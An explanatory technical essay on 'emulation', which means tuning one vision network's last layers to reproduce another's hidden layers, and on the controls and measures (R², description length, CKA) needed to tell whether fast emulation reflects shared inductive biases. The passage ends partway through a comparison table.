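# Can the last layers of one vision network be quickly tuned to reproduce another's hidden layers, and would that show shared inductive biases?

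## The question and the terms it uses

A deep vision network is a computer program that learns from example images to recognise what a picture shows. It turns pixels into an answer through a long series of arithmetic steps, called layers. Training determines the intermediate results, which nobody specifies in advance. Two networks that start from different random numbers and train on different photographs may both learn to tell dogs from cats, but it isn't obvious whether their intermediate results are similar.

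Emulation is one way to compare two trained networks. Researchers hold most of the first network fixed, retrain only its last few layers, and measure how quickly those layers learn to reproduce the output of a hidden layer in the second. Quick success would suggest that the networks have something in common, but it is harder to say whether that is a similar way of learning or only similar training data.

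### What happens to an image inside a network

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of positions with three numbers at each, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small squares of weights, perhaps three positions by three. The network multiplies the numbers in one patch of the image by the filter's weights, adds up the products and stores the sum, then moves the filter one step along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters and produces a stack of feature maps, which are the input to the next layer. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear step.

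*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a standard example of a vision network. Its 50-layer version takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer turns the image into 64 feature maps of 112 by 112, and later stages shrink the maps to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side while increasing their number to 2,048. The network then averages each map down to one number, and a last layer converts the 2,048 averages into scores for 1,000 classes. Shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, so the block only has to learn a change to its input.

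A vision transformer instead cuts the same image into patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels makes 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), which is 768 long in the "Base" model. It adds a learned vector to mark each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, and then a small network that processes each vector separately. The transformer computes its answer from the class token's final state.

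A hidden layer is any layer between input and output, and its activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. After the 14-by-14 stage, the 50-layer ResNet holds 1,024 maps, or 200,704 activations per image, and the Base transformer holds about 151,000 after each of its layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a composition of layers, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, and define the representation at layer $l$ as the table of activations the first $l$ layers produce for a fixed set of images, with one row per image and one column per unit. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so unit 57 in one network need not correspond to unit 57 in another, and subtracting one table from the other is a poor measure of how similar they are. One table must first be fitted to the other, and emulation does this by tuning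 the first network's own last layers.

### How training sets the weights

The weights start out random. Training shows the network an image, measures how wrong its answer is with a number called the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x^t; \theta^t)$$

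Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\ell$ for the loss on the current image and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, in batches of 256, for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the photographs.

Freezing a layer means leaving its weights out of these updates. Practitioners routinely do this when they adapt a trained network to a new task. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes the usual procedure, which is to copy the first $n$ layers of a trained network, add new layers on top and train those on the new task, with the copied layers either frozen or trained as well. It starts from the observation that first-layer features are general and last-layer features are specific to the classes the network learned, so features must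 change from general to specific somewhere in between. Emulation also keeps the copied layers frozen, but it trains the layers above them, whether new or retained from the original network, to match another network's activations instead of a set of labels.

### The question, stated exactly

Call the network that does the imitating the source, A, and the one it imitates the target, B. Cut A after layer $k$. Everything up to the cut is the trunk, which stays frozen; everything after it is the tail, whose weights $\phi$ are free to change. Cut B at layer $j$ and ignore the rest of it. For an image $x$, the trunk produces activations $A_{\le k}(x)$, the tail turns these into $g_\phi(A_{\le k}(x))$, and the aim is to come close to B's activations $B_j(x)$. Tuning therefore minimises

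$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert g_\phi\big(A_{\le k}(x_i)\big) - B_j(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

over $N$ training images. The test comes on images that played no part in the tuning. A natural score is R², the share of the variation in B's activations that the tail's output accounts for. Emulation is fast if a good score takes few steps or few images, and "few" has meaning only beside a comparison, such as the same tail on an untrained trunk.

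The trunk limits what any tail can achieve. If two images produce identical activations at the cut but different activations in B's layer $j$, no choice of $\phi$ can reproduce B's activations for both. The experimenter also has to replace at least A's final layer, because A's tail ends in 1,000 class scores and B's hidden layer may hold 200,704 numbers. A fully connected replacement with 2,048 inputs and 200,704 outputs would have more than 400 million weights, compared with 307 million in the whole of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' "Large" transformer. A tail of that size is hardly a light adjustment to A, and its success might owe more to its own flexibility than to anything in the trunk.

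### Inductive bias

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training images equally well, so something other than the images must determine which one training produces. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as what lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. In practice the term covers the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and the objective (the loss that training minimises).

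Convolution is the textbook case. Suppose a layer maps a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to a hidden grid of the same size. With a separate weight for every pair of positions it needs $10^{12}$ weights, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, calculates. A convolutional layer computes instead

$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta} \sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta} V_{a,b} \, X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

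where $X$ is the input, $H$ the output, $u$ a constant and $V$ the filter. $V$ has no index for the position $(i,j)$, which means that the same filter applies everywhere in the image. That restriction alone brings the count down to 4 million. The limit $\Delta$ adds a restriction to nearby pixels, and a few hundred weights remain. A layer of this kind that has learned to respond to an ear in the top left corner will respond to the same ear in the bottom right, though no training image ever showed one there.

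Biases of this sort affect how fast a network learns as well as what it learns, so the speed of emulation looks worth measuring. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed convolutional teacher. One student reused its filter at every position, as the teacher did. The other received the same patches but had separate weights at each of the $P$ positions. With uncorrelated inputs, both students followed the same learning trajectory, but the filter-sharing student moved along it exactly $P$ times faster.

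In natural images, however, neighbouring regions resemble each other. When Mori and Weber added correlation between positions and tuned the learning rate to the length of training, the student without filter sharing had the lower error early on, and the convolutional student overtook it only later. So even in a small, exactly solvable model, the student that shares the teacher's bias can be slower to imitate it at first. This is a reason for caution when inferring a shared bias from the first few hundred steps of a learning curve.

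One can't infer a network's inductive bias from its architecture either. The vision transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, because its attention steps connect all patches from the start and it must learn from data which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it fell a few percentage points short of comparable ResNets when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but that with 14 million to 300 million images "large scale training trumps inductive bias". *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) treated every pixel as a separate input vector, which removes even the grouping of pixels into patches, and the networks still performed well. Enough data can apparently teach a network what a different architecture would have built in.

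A network's inductive bias also depends on its initial weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used an earlier round of training to adapt the initial weights of 430 small models, spanning four architectures, to the kind of task being tested. They compared these models with networks of the same architectures that started from random weights. In one task, the models had to learn a concept from five labelled pictures. The randomly initialised networks reached 64% to 72% accuracy after 200 steps, depending on the architecture, while those with adapted weights reached 82% to 86% after a single step. Initial weights can therefore give different architectures nearly the same bias, or give one architecture very different biases. This complicates emulation, because a tail that starts from A's trained weights brings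 to the new task a bias shaped by A's training images.

### Three claims that fast emulation might support

If the tail of A quickly learns to reproduce B's layer $j$ on new images, one might conclude that A's trunk still holds the information in B's layer (retention), that it holds this information in an easily used form (usability), or that the same inductive biases led both networks to it (shared bias). These conclusions need quite different evidence, though people easily move from one to the next.

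Retention requires only that some function, however complicated, map the trunk's activations to B's. The raw pixels meet this requirement because B computes its layer from them, and a scrambled copy of the image meets it too. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of what different fields mean by "representation", gives the example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it.

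Usability demands more, because a reader of limited power must be able to get the information out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones. The usable information that activations $Z$ carry about a quantity $Y$ is then

$$U_{\mathcal{V}} = h_0 - h_Z$$

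where $h_0$ is the uncertainty the best permitted predictor has about $Y$ without seeing $Z$, and $h_Z$ is the uncertainty that remains once it has seen $Z$. R² is a special case. Processing can never add information in the ordinary sense, but it can add usable information, and this is a fair description of what the layers of a vision network do to pixels. No reader can extract what is absent, so usability implies retention; the encrypted file shows that the reverse fails.

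The strength of a usability claim depends on the reader. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) uses as its reader a separate neural network with the same kinds of operations as the later layers, which is close to a tail. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show that activations that differ for a rigid reader may be equivalent for a more flexible one. Success with five retrained layers is therefore weaker evidence about the trunk than success with a single matrix. They also stress that direction matters. Any layer of a network can be turned into the next one perfectly by the operation that connects them, but the reverse often fails because information has been lost. So emulating B from A does not establish whether B could emulate A.

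Even a strong usability result would not establish that A uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between what an observer can decode from a network and what the network's later computations depend on.

The claim of shared bias takes it as given that the two networks have usable information in common, and adds that shared biases are the cause. This makes it a stronger claim than usability. Retention and usability describe the finished networks, so both could be checked from the weights without knowing how the networks were trained. Showing shared bias also requires ruling out other explanations. Two networks with quite different biases could learn the same information because their training photographs, though different, show the same sorts of object, or because both had to sort the photographs into the same classes.

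### The state of the evidence

As of December 2026, no published run of exactly this experiment has turned up. The closest recent work is on language models. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps from one model's activations to another's for 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models, using a squared-error objective like the one above and only 1,030 training conversations. Their maps reconstructed the target's activations on unseen prompts better than earlier methods did. But they trained a small separate network that took all the source's layers as input, and kept the source itself frozen. When they restricted the map to one source layer for each target layer, every retrieval score (how reliably a reconstruction picks out the right prompt's activations) got worse. If vision networks behave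 the same way, the activations at the single layer where A is cut will give the tail less usable information than all of A's layers together contain.

The answer for vision has to come from other closely related experiments, each of which changes one part of the design. Some replace the last layers with a single matrix, some join half of one network to half of another, and some retrain far more than the last layers.

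## How the emulation experiment works and what it must control for

The experimenter must choose the images, where to cut each network and the size of the tail. Any of these choices can change the score even when the networks' similarity stays the same, so the score means little until the experimenter repeats the procedure under several control conditions.

### Running the experiment

Network A, whose last layers are tuned, and network B, whose hidden layers they are meant to reproduce, have to see the same images. If the images come from A's training set, A's activations may be unrepresentative, because training has already adjusted A's weights to those images. If they come from B's training set, tuning A's last layers on them gives A some of the experience that was supposed to differ between the networks. Images from neither set avoid both problems but may show things that neither network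 has learned to recognise. The safest approach is to use all three sources and check whether the result holds.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) published the closest procedure in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They used linear maps to predict the layers of one vision network from those of another, and tested whether the best-scoring source shared the target's architecture. The matching architecture stood out as clearly with photographs crawled from the web as with ImageNet photographs, which the targets had trained on, and often more clearly. It stood out least with pictures of textures and noise, although that set had only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000. Images that neither network trained on therefore seem acceptable, provided they look like ordinary pictures of things.

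The experimenter next passes every image through B once, since B never changes, and stores the activations of layer $j$. A layer with 200,704 activations takes up about 40 gigabytes for 50,000 images, so experimenters commonly keep only a sample of the units. Han and colleagues kept 3,000 per layer.

The tail's output must then match B's layer in shape. Suppose A's trunk ends after the 14-by-14 stage of the 50-layer ResNet, with 1,024 maps, and B is the Base vision transformer. Without the class token, B's 196 patch vectors also form a 14-by-14 grid, so the tail can predict the 768 numbers at each position from the 1,024 numbers at the same position in A. A 1-by-1 convolution, which applies the same matrix at every position, does this with about 786,000 weights, while a fully connected layer would need 30 billion. If the two grids differ in size, the experimenter must interpolate or average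 one of them. Resizing A's maps is better, because averaging B's makes the target easier by no longer requiring the tail to reproduce where in the image a feature occurs.

Tuning and scoring the tail takes three separate groups of images: one to tune the weights, one to choose settings such as the learning rate, and one for the final score. On this last group, with $\bar{B}_j$ for the average of B's activations,

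$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert g_\phi(A_{\le k}(x_i)) - B_j(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert B_j(x_i) - \bar{B}_j \rVert^2}$$

A perfect tail scores 1, a tail that always outputs the average scores 0, and a tail that does worse than the average scores below 0. The formula pools the errors of all units, so the features that vary most count most. A tail can therefore score well while missing features that vary little but that B needs.

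A functional test checks for this by feeding the emulated activations into B's remaining layers, $h$, which stay frozen. The test replaces B's normal output, $h(B_j(x))$, with $h(g_\phi(A_{\le k}(x)))$. Almudévar and Ortega score such a joined network by dividing its accuracy by B's own. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, instead take the joined network's loss with the best available connecting function and subtract the lowest loss that networks of B's kind can reach. Both works allow the connecting function to learn from the correct answers. An emulating tail learns only from B's activations, which makes the test harder to pass.

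R² and the functional test can disagree. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. As R² approached 1, the joined network became almost certain to keep at least 95% of the original accuracy, but many pairs with a low R² kept it too. They trained separate maps for the two scores, so their results don't show how often the same map would pass one test and fail the other. They also found that joined networks did better at sorting images into 20 broad classes than into the 100 narrower classes within them, so a functional test should use the finest classes that B can distinguish.

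### Where the trunk ends

The final layers of a classifier discard information. For instance, a ResNet loses track of where in the image a feature appeared when it averages its last 7-by-7 maps. If the trunk ends before that step, the tail can skip the averaging and use the positions. A high score would then show that the 7-by-7 maps still contain positions, but nothing about A's final layers, because the tail has replaced them. If the trunk ends just after the first layer, the experiment is little more than training a new network to copy B.

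If the tail could compute any function, moving the cut later could not raise the best possible R², since each layer works only from the output of the one before. But a tail of limited size may do better from a later cut, because A's earlier layers have already done part of the computation. Retuning the layers of A that remain after the cut changes both the tail's starting point and its size, since a later cut leaves fewer layers. Using a new tail of the same design at every cut keeps the size fixed, and a plot of R² against the position of the cut then shows where the information becomes hard to recover.

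The tail also has to be small, for a reason that *Transformations between deep neural networks* (Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis, 2020) takes from topology. Suppose the images vary in $d$ independent ways, as pictures of one rotating object vary with its angle. Then almost any $2d+1$ smooth measurements are enough to tell all the images apart. The paper's example is the line from −1 to 1, where the single measurement $x(x-2a)$ gives the same value at two different points, but three such measurements with different random values of $a$ can almost always tell all the points apart. A network's units are measurements of this kind. If every layer has at least $2d+1$ units, some function will turn A's activations into B's almost regardless of what either network has learned. Such a function may not exist if a layer gives different images the same activations.

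Real photographs vary in a large, unknown number of ways, and the theorem shows only that a function exists, not that a tail could learn it from a few thousand images. Still, success with an unlimited tail and unlimited data would tell us very little about shared inductive biases. The experiment becomes informative when the tail is small or learns from little data, which is why speed matters.

### Measuring "quickly"

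The simplest measure of speed is the number of training steps the tail needs to reach a fixed R². Unfortunately, it depends heavily on the scale of the trunk's activations. Take a tail that is a single matrix, trained by gradient descent on all the images at once. Along a direction in which the activations have variance $\lambda$, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights by

$$1 - 2\eta\lambda$$

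where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.25$, the error halves at every step along a direction of variance 1. Along a direction of variance 0.01 it takes 138 steps to halve. A trunk can thus look slow when the useful information is all there but happens to lie in small variations. Rescaling the activations would speed up the tail without adding any information. Anyone who counts steps should at least put all trunks on the same scale and choose the best learning rate for each one separately.

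Counting images avoids most of this. The experimenter trains the tail as far as it will usefully go on $n$ images, scores it, and repeats with larger $n$. The measure is the smallest number that reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n_\tau = \min\{\, n : R^2(n) \ge \tau \,\}$$

This adapts a proposal by Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, to fix the loss and measure how much data it takes to reach it. They showed that the usual practice of comparing losses at a fixed amount of data can mislead. They trained small classifiers to read handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the last hidden layer of a network trained on small colour photographs, and from a compressed code produced by a network trained to reconstruct the digits. The compressed code gave the lowest loss with 60 labelled digits but the highest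 with 31,936. To reach a loss of 0.1, the classifier needed 3,395 digits with the photograph network's features and 31,936 with pixels, and it never reached that loss with the compressed code. An emulation experiment that compares trunks at a single number of images could likewise favour the wrong one.

Prequential code length combines the final quality of the predictions with the amount of data it took to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it through two people, both of whom have a network's activations for a set of examples. Only the sender has the labels, and the aim is to transmit them in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of labels with a fixed code. Both people then train the same probe on that block, from the same random seed, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next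 block. Good predictions make for short messages. Both retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. Nobody ever has to transmit the probe, because each side can train its own copy. The total length is

$$L = -\sum_{b=1}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in \text{block } b} \log_2 p_{b-1}(y_i \mid z_i)$$

where $z_i$ stands for the activations, $y_i$ for the label and $p_{b-1}$ for the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$; $p_0$ is the fixed code. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early, so $L$ behaves much like the area under a learning curve. An alternative method counts the bits in the probe's weights directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it often gives looser estimates, although the two methods agreed in Voita and Titov's experiments.

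In emulation, $y_i$ is B's activation vector and the probe is the tail. The tail's output serves as the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose variance equals the average squared error that remains, the residual variance. The full cost of sending a decimal number depends on how many digits one sends, but this cancels when comparing two codes. Suppose that B's activations have $d$ dimensions, each scaled to variance 1. Compared with a code that always predicts the average, the saving is

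$$\text{bits saved} = \sum_b n_b \, \frac{d}{2} \log_2 \frac{1}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of images in block $b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ is the residual variance, on that block, of a tail trained on all earlier blocks.

In an invented example, the target has 10 dimensions, and the images arrive in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. One tail is attached to a trained trunk and an identical tail to a random one.

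| Images in block | Residual variance, trained trunk | Bits saved | Residual variance, random trunk | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Total: 800 | | 6,500 | | 3,000 |

The trained trunk saves more than twice as many bits as the random trunk. By the simpler measure, the trained trunk reaches an R² of 0.5 after 100 images, and the random trunk reaches it after 200. The trained trunk reaches 0.75 after 200 images, but the random trunk still hasn't reached 0.75 after 400.

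The total saving grows with the size of the dataset. Another 400 images at the same residual variances would widen the gap by 2,000 bits, though neither tail would have learned anything new. Whitney and colleagues avoid this by adding up only the cost above a fixed tolerance, a quantity they call surplus description length:

$$\sum_{n} \big[\, L(n) - \varepsilon \,\big]_+$$

$L(n)$ is the expected loss on the next example after training on $n$ examples, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss, and the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. If the tolerance corresponds to a residual variance of 0.5, the trained trunk in the example has a surplus of 500 bits and the random trunk has 1,000. At a residual variance of 0.25, the trained trunk has 1,500 bits and the random trunk has at least 5,000, which is still rising.

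These measures connect to usable information, also called V-information, which is the drop in a permitted predictor's uncertainty once it sees the activations. Xu and colleagues show how R² follows from it. Let the permitted predictors be Gaussians with a fixed variance of ½ in each dimension, centred on some linear function of the activations. The uncertainty is then the expected squared error plus a constant, and the constant cancels:

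$$U_{\mathcal{V}} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{MSE} = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the target's total variance and $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the best predictor's mean squared error. Almudévar and Ortega apply the same step to predictors in general, so the R² that a tail would reach with unlimited images is its usable information on a scale from 0 to 1. Code length also accounts for how hard the predictor is to learn. Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating usable information from $N$ examples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that their bound on this error is larger for a more flexible family of predictors. A bigger tail therefore needs more images for a trustworthy score.

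The numbers also depend on the code. With a variance fixed at 1, the savings in the example would be about 3,600 and 2,200 bits, and the trained trunk's advantage would fall from a factor of 2.2 to 1.7. Researchers would therefore have to report which code they used.

### What each control isolates

The **random trunk** control keeps A's architecture and the tail but gives the trunk untrained weights, as studies of linear maps between networks also do. Any advantage of the trained trunk over this control comes from A's training. However, the architecture alone already imposes a consistent arrangement on images. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared networks by the ten images each one places closest to a given image. Two untrained vision networks with the same architecture but different random weights shared 72% to 89% of these neighbours, while a trained and an untrained network shared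 only 9% to 28%. Subtracting the random trunk's score removes the architecture's contribution, which is right for measuring what A learned. But architecture is one of the inductive biases in question, so the subtraction may also remove part of what the experimenter hopes to find.

Training also changes general properties of the weights that may have little to do with what the network has learned about images. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested such properties by copying them from trained networks onto random ones, one at a time, and measuring how well the input could be recovered from each layer. No single property explained the gap between trained and random networks across all the models. In one set of layers in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, the best single property explained 32% of the gap. A gap between trained and random trunks is therefore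 unlikely to be due to one simple property of the weights, but a careful experiment would include a few random trunks that are each given one property of a trained trunk.

Two networks can differ more in how quickly a probe learns from them than in the probe's final accuracy. Voita and Titov trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a language model, and from a version of it with random weights above the first layer. Accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one. The code length, which is shorter when a probe learns faster, was 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one.

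**Reinitialised tail.** This control gives the tail random weights but keeps A's trained trunk. Comparing it with a tail that keeps its original weights shows how much of the tuning speed came from what A's last layers had already learned. The final layer is new in both cases.

**Whole network from scratch.** All of A's layers start from random weights and learn to reproduce B's layer. If this network needs no more images than the tail on a trained trunk, A's training didn't help. Because this network has many more adjustable weights than the tail, the number of images is a fairer comparison than the number of steps.

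One control is to train the same tail directly on raw pixels, without a trunk. The pixels contain all the information B received, so if the tail fails, either it is too limited or it had too few training images. If it succeeds, the target is easy enough to reproduce that success with A's trunk is little evidence about A.

**A second copy of B.** The last control replaces A with a network that has B's architecture and B's training images but started from a different random seed. Call it B′. Even B′ won't reproduce B exactly, so its score gives a realistic ceiling. An R² of 0.6 is impressive if B′ reaches 0.65 and mediocre if it reaches 0.95. One can place A on a scale between the random trunk and the ceiling:

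$$\frac{R^2_{A} - R^2_{\text{random}}}{R^2_{B'} - R^2_{\text{random}}}$$

A can exceed this ceiling. Han and colleagues included a second copy of the target's architecture among their sources, and it gave the best predictions for most layers. But for several layers of three of the networks, a different architecture predicted better. For example, some layers of ResNet18 were closest to those of CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections (loops that feed a layer's output back into it) that ResNet18 lacks. All of these networks had trained on the same photographs. A score at the ceiling is therefore poor evidence that A and B share an architecture, let alone inductive biases in general.

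### Changing the target instead of the source

Another control keeps the source but trains the tail on a different target. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this idea for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a probe to predict these labels, which it could only do by memorising words. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model.

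Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make the larger probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer worked, and training on fewer examples also worked for parts of speech. Stopping training after a fixed number of steps didn't help, which is another reason to measure the speed of emulation in images rather than steps. Code length can also help. At ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), but the control task's code was much longer (302,000 bits against 173,000).

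The method needs changes to work for emulation. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised a word's random label can reuse it on the test sentences. If every image had its own random target, no tail could score above zero on new images, because photographs don't recur. A control target therefore has to be something the tail could in principle work out from a new image.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests one possible control. The paper describes probes of a language model's internal states at successive points in its written reasoning. The probes could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only useful clue. An emulation experiment could do the same with image class, shuffling B's activations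 among images of the same class so that the tail could learn only the average activations for each class. If the tail scores no higher on B's real activations than on the shuffled ones, it has learned nothing about B's layer beyond those averages. This is a serious possibility whenever A and B were trained on the same classes.

A hidden layer of an untrained copy of B is another candidate, since its activations are still a fixed function of the image. A tail that learns them as fast as it learns the trained B's activations can probably learn to reproduce almost anything.

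*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, arguing that predicting fixed random labels is a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language, and that the best model for it memorises the labels. This objection applies less to the untrained copy of B, because the tail has to compute that copy's activations for unseen images. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. Its prompt-based method, which relies heavily on the language model, reached 74.5% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. By the logic of control tasks, this made it the least selective probe tested, although a separate test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a trained network can itself help with learning arbitrary tasks.

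A trained vision trunk might also make any target easier to learn, because its features are varied. Testing both the trained and untrained A trunks on both the trained and untrained B targets controls for this. If training A speeds up emulation of the trained B much more than emulation of the untrained B, then A's trunk holds something specific to what B learned.

### What the possible outcomes would show

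The table assumes the same images, tail design and tuning effort in every condition, except where a row changes one of them. Several rows can apply at once.

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The trained trunk does no better than the random trunk | A's training contributed nothing measurable; the architecture and the tail explain the score |
| The tail does as well on raw pixels as on A's trunk | The target is too easy for this tail, and the result says little about A |
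| The whole network from scratch needs as few images as the tail on A's trunk | A's training gives no head start in learning B's layer |
| The tail is fast with A's old weights and slow with random ones | Part of the speed comes from what A's last layers had learned |
| The score is high from an early cut and low from a late one, with the same tail | A's later layers discard the information or make it hard to use |
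| The score is no higher than with B's activations shuffled within each class | The tail has recovered the class of the image and nothing more |
| The tail learns an untrained copy of B just as fast | The tail is a good general imitator, and its speed is no sign of a match with what B learned |
| R² is high, but the rest of B gives wrong answers | The tail misses weak features that B relies on |
| R² is low, but the rest of B still gives right answers | The tail captures what B needs for its classes, and the rest of the layer differs |
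| A emulates B well, but B emulates A poorly | A's trunk holds usable information that B's layer lacks |
| A's trunk beats the random trunk, the pixels and the shuffled target, and comes close to the second copy of B | A's trunk holds most of what a retrained B would hold, in an easily used form; the cause could be shared inductive biases, similar images or the same classes |

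## How alike separately trained networks are before anything is tuned

If a hidden layer of B were a rotated copy of a layer of A, a tail made of a single matrix could reproduce it. Researchers can check how close real networks come to this without training a tail, by running the same images through both networks and comparing the activations.

### Matching units one to one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early comparison of this kind in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four convolutional networks with the same architecture on the same ImageNet photographs, starting from different random weights. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each unit in one network, they calculated how strongly its activations correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of another. They then paired the units in two ways: one gave each unit its best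 match, even if another unit already had the same partner, and the other gave every unit a partner of its own.

In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3. The share of units with no match correlated above 0.5 rose from 17% in the first layer to 37% in the second, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features, but that each had also learned rarer features the other lacked.

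A unit can lack a partner even when both networks represent the same features equally well. For example, one network might use six units for faces and the other five, which leaves one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a single matrix to predict one network's units from the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict each unit of the other network fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second.

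From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not say why. In the fifth layer, the error after 4,500 training steps was 0.484 with no penalty and 0.477 with the heaviest one, so letting the predictions use every unit did not help. The features may have differed, or the training may have gone badly. Emulation has the same problem, since a tail that fails after a few thousand steps may only have been hard to train.

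### Comparing how two networks arrange images

Another approach ignores individual units and asks whether two networks treat the same images as similar. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the most widely used score of this kind, centered kernel alignment or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables of two layers for the same $n$ images, with each column shifted so that its average is zero. Linear CKA is

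$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. It also equals the result of a different calculation: for each network, make a table of the dot products between all pairs of images, then multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up. CKA is high when images that are alike in one network are alike in the other.

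Suppose that the images are a white dog, a black dog, a white cat and a black cat. Network B has one unit, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Network A has the same unit and a second one for colour, which is $c$ for white animals and $-c$ for black ones. Then $\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2 = 16$, $\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F = 4$ and $\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F = 4\sqrt{1+c^4}$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^4}}$$

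The score is 0.97 with a weak colour unit ($c = 0.5$) and 0.24 with a strong one ($c = 2$), although A contains the same information in both cases.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which images are close together. For each image $i$, list the $k$ images whose activations are closest to it in network A, $N_k^A(i)$, and do the same for B. The score is the average share of the lists that the networks have in common:

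$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \rvert}{k}$$

In the example with $k = 1$, the closest image to the white dog in B is the black dog. In A, it is the black dog when the colour unit is weak and the white cat when it is strong. The table also shows the R² that a linear map would reach in each direction.

| Colour unit in A | CKA | Neighbour overlap | R², predicting B from A | R², predicting A from B |
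|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($c = 0.5$) | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
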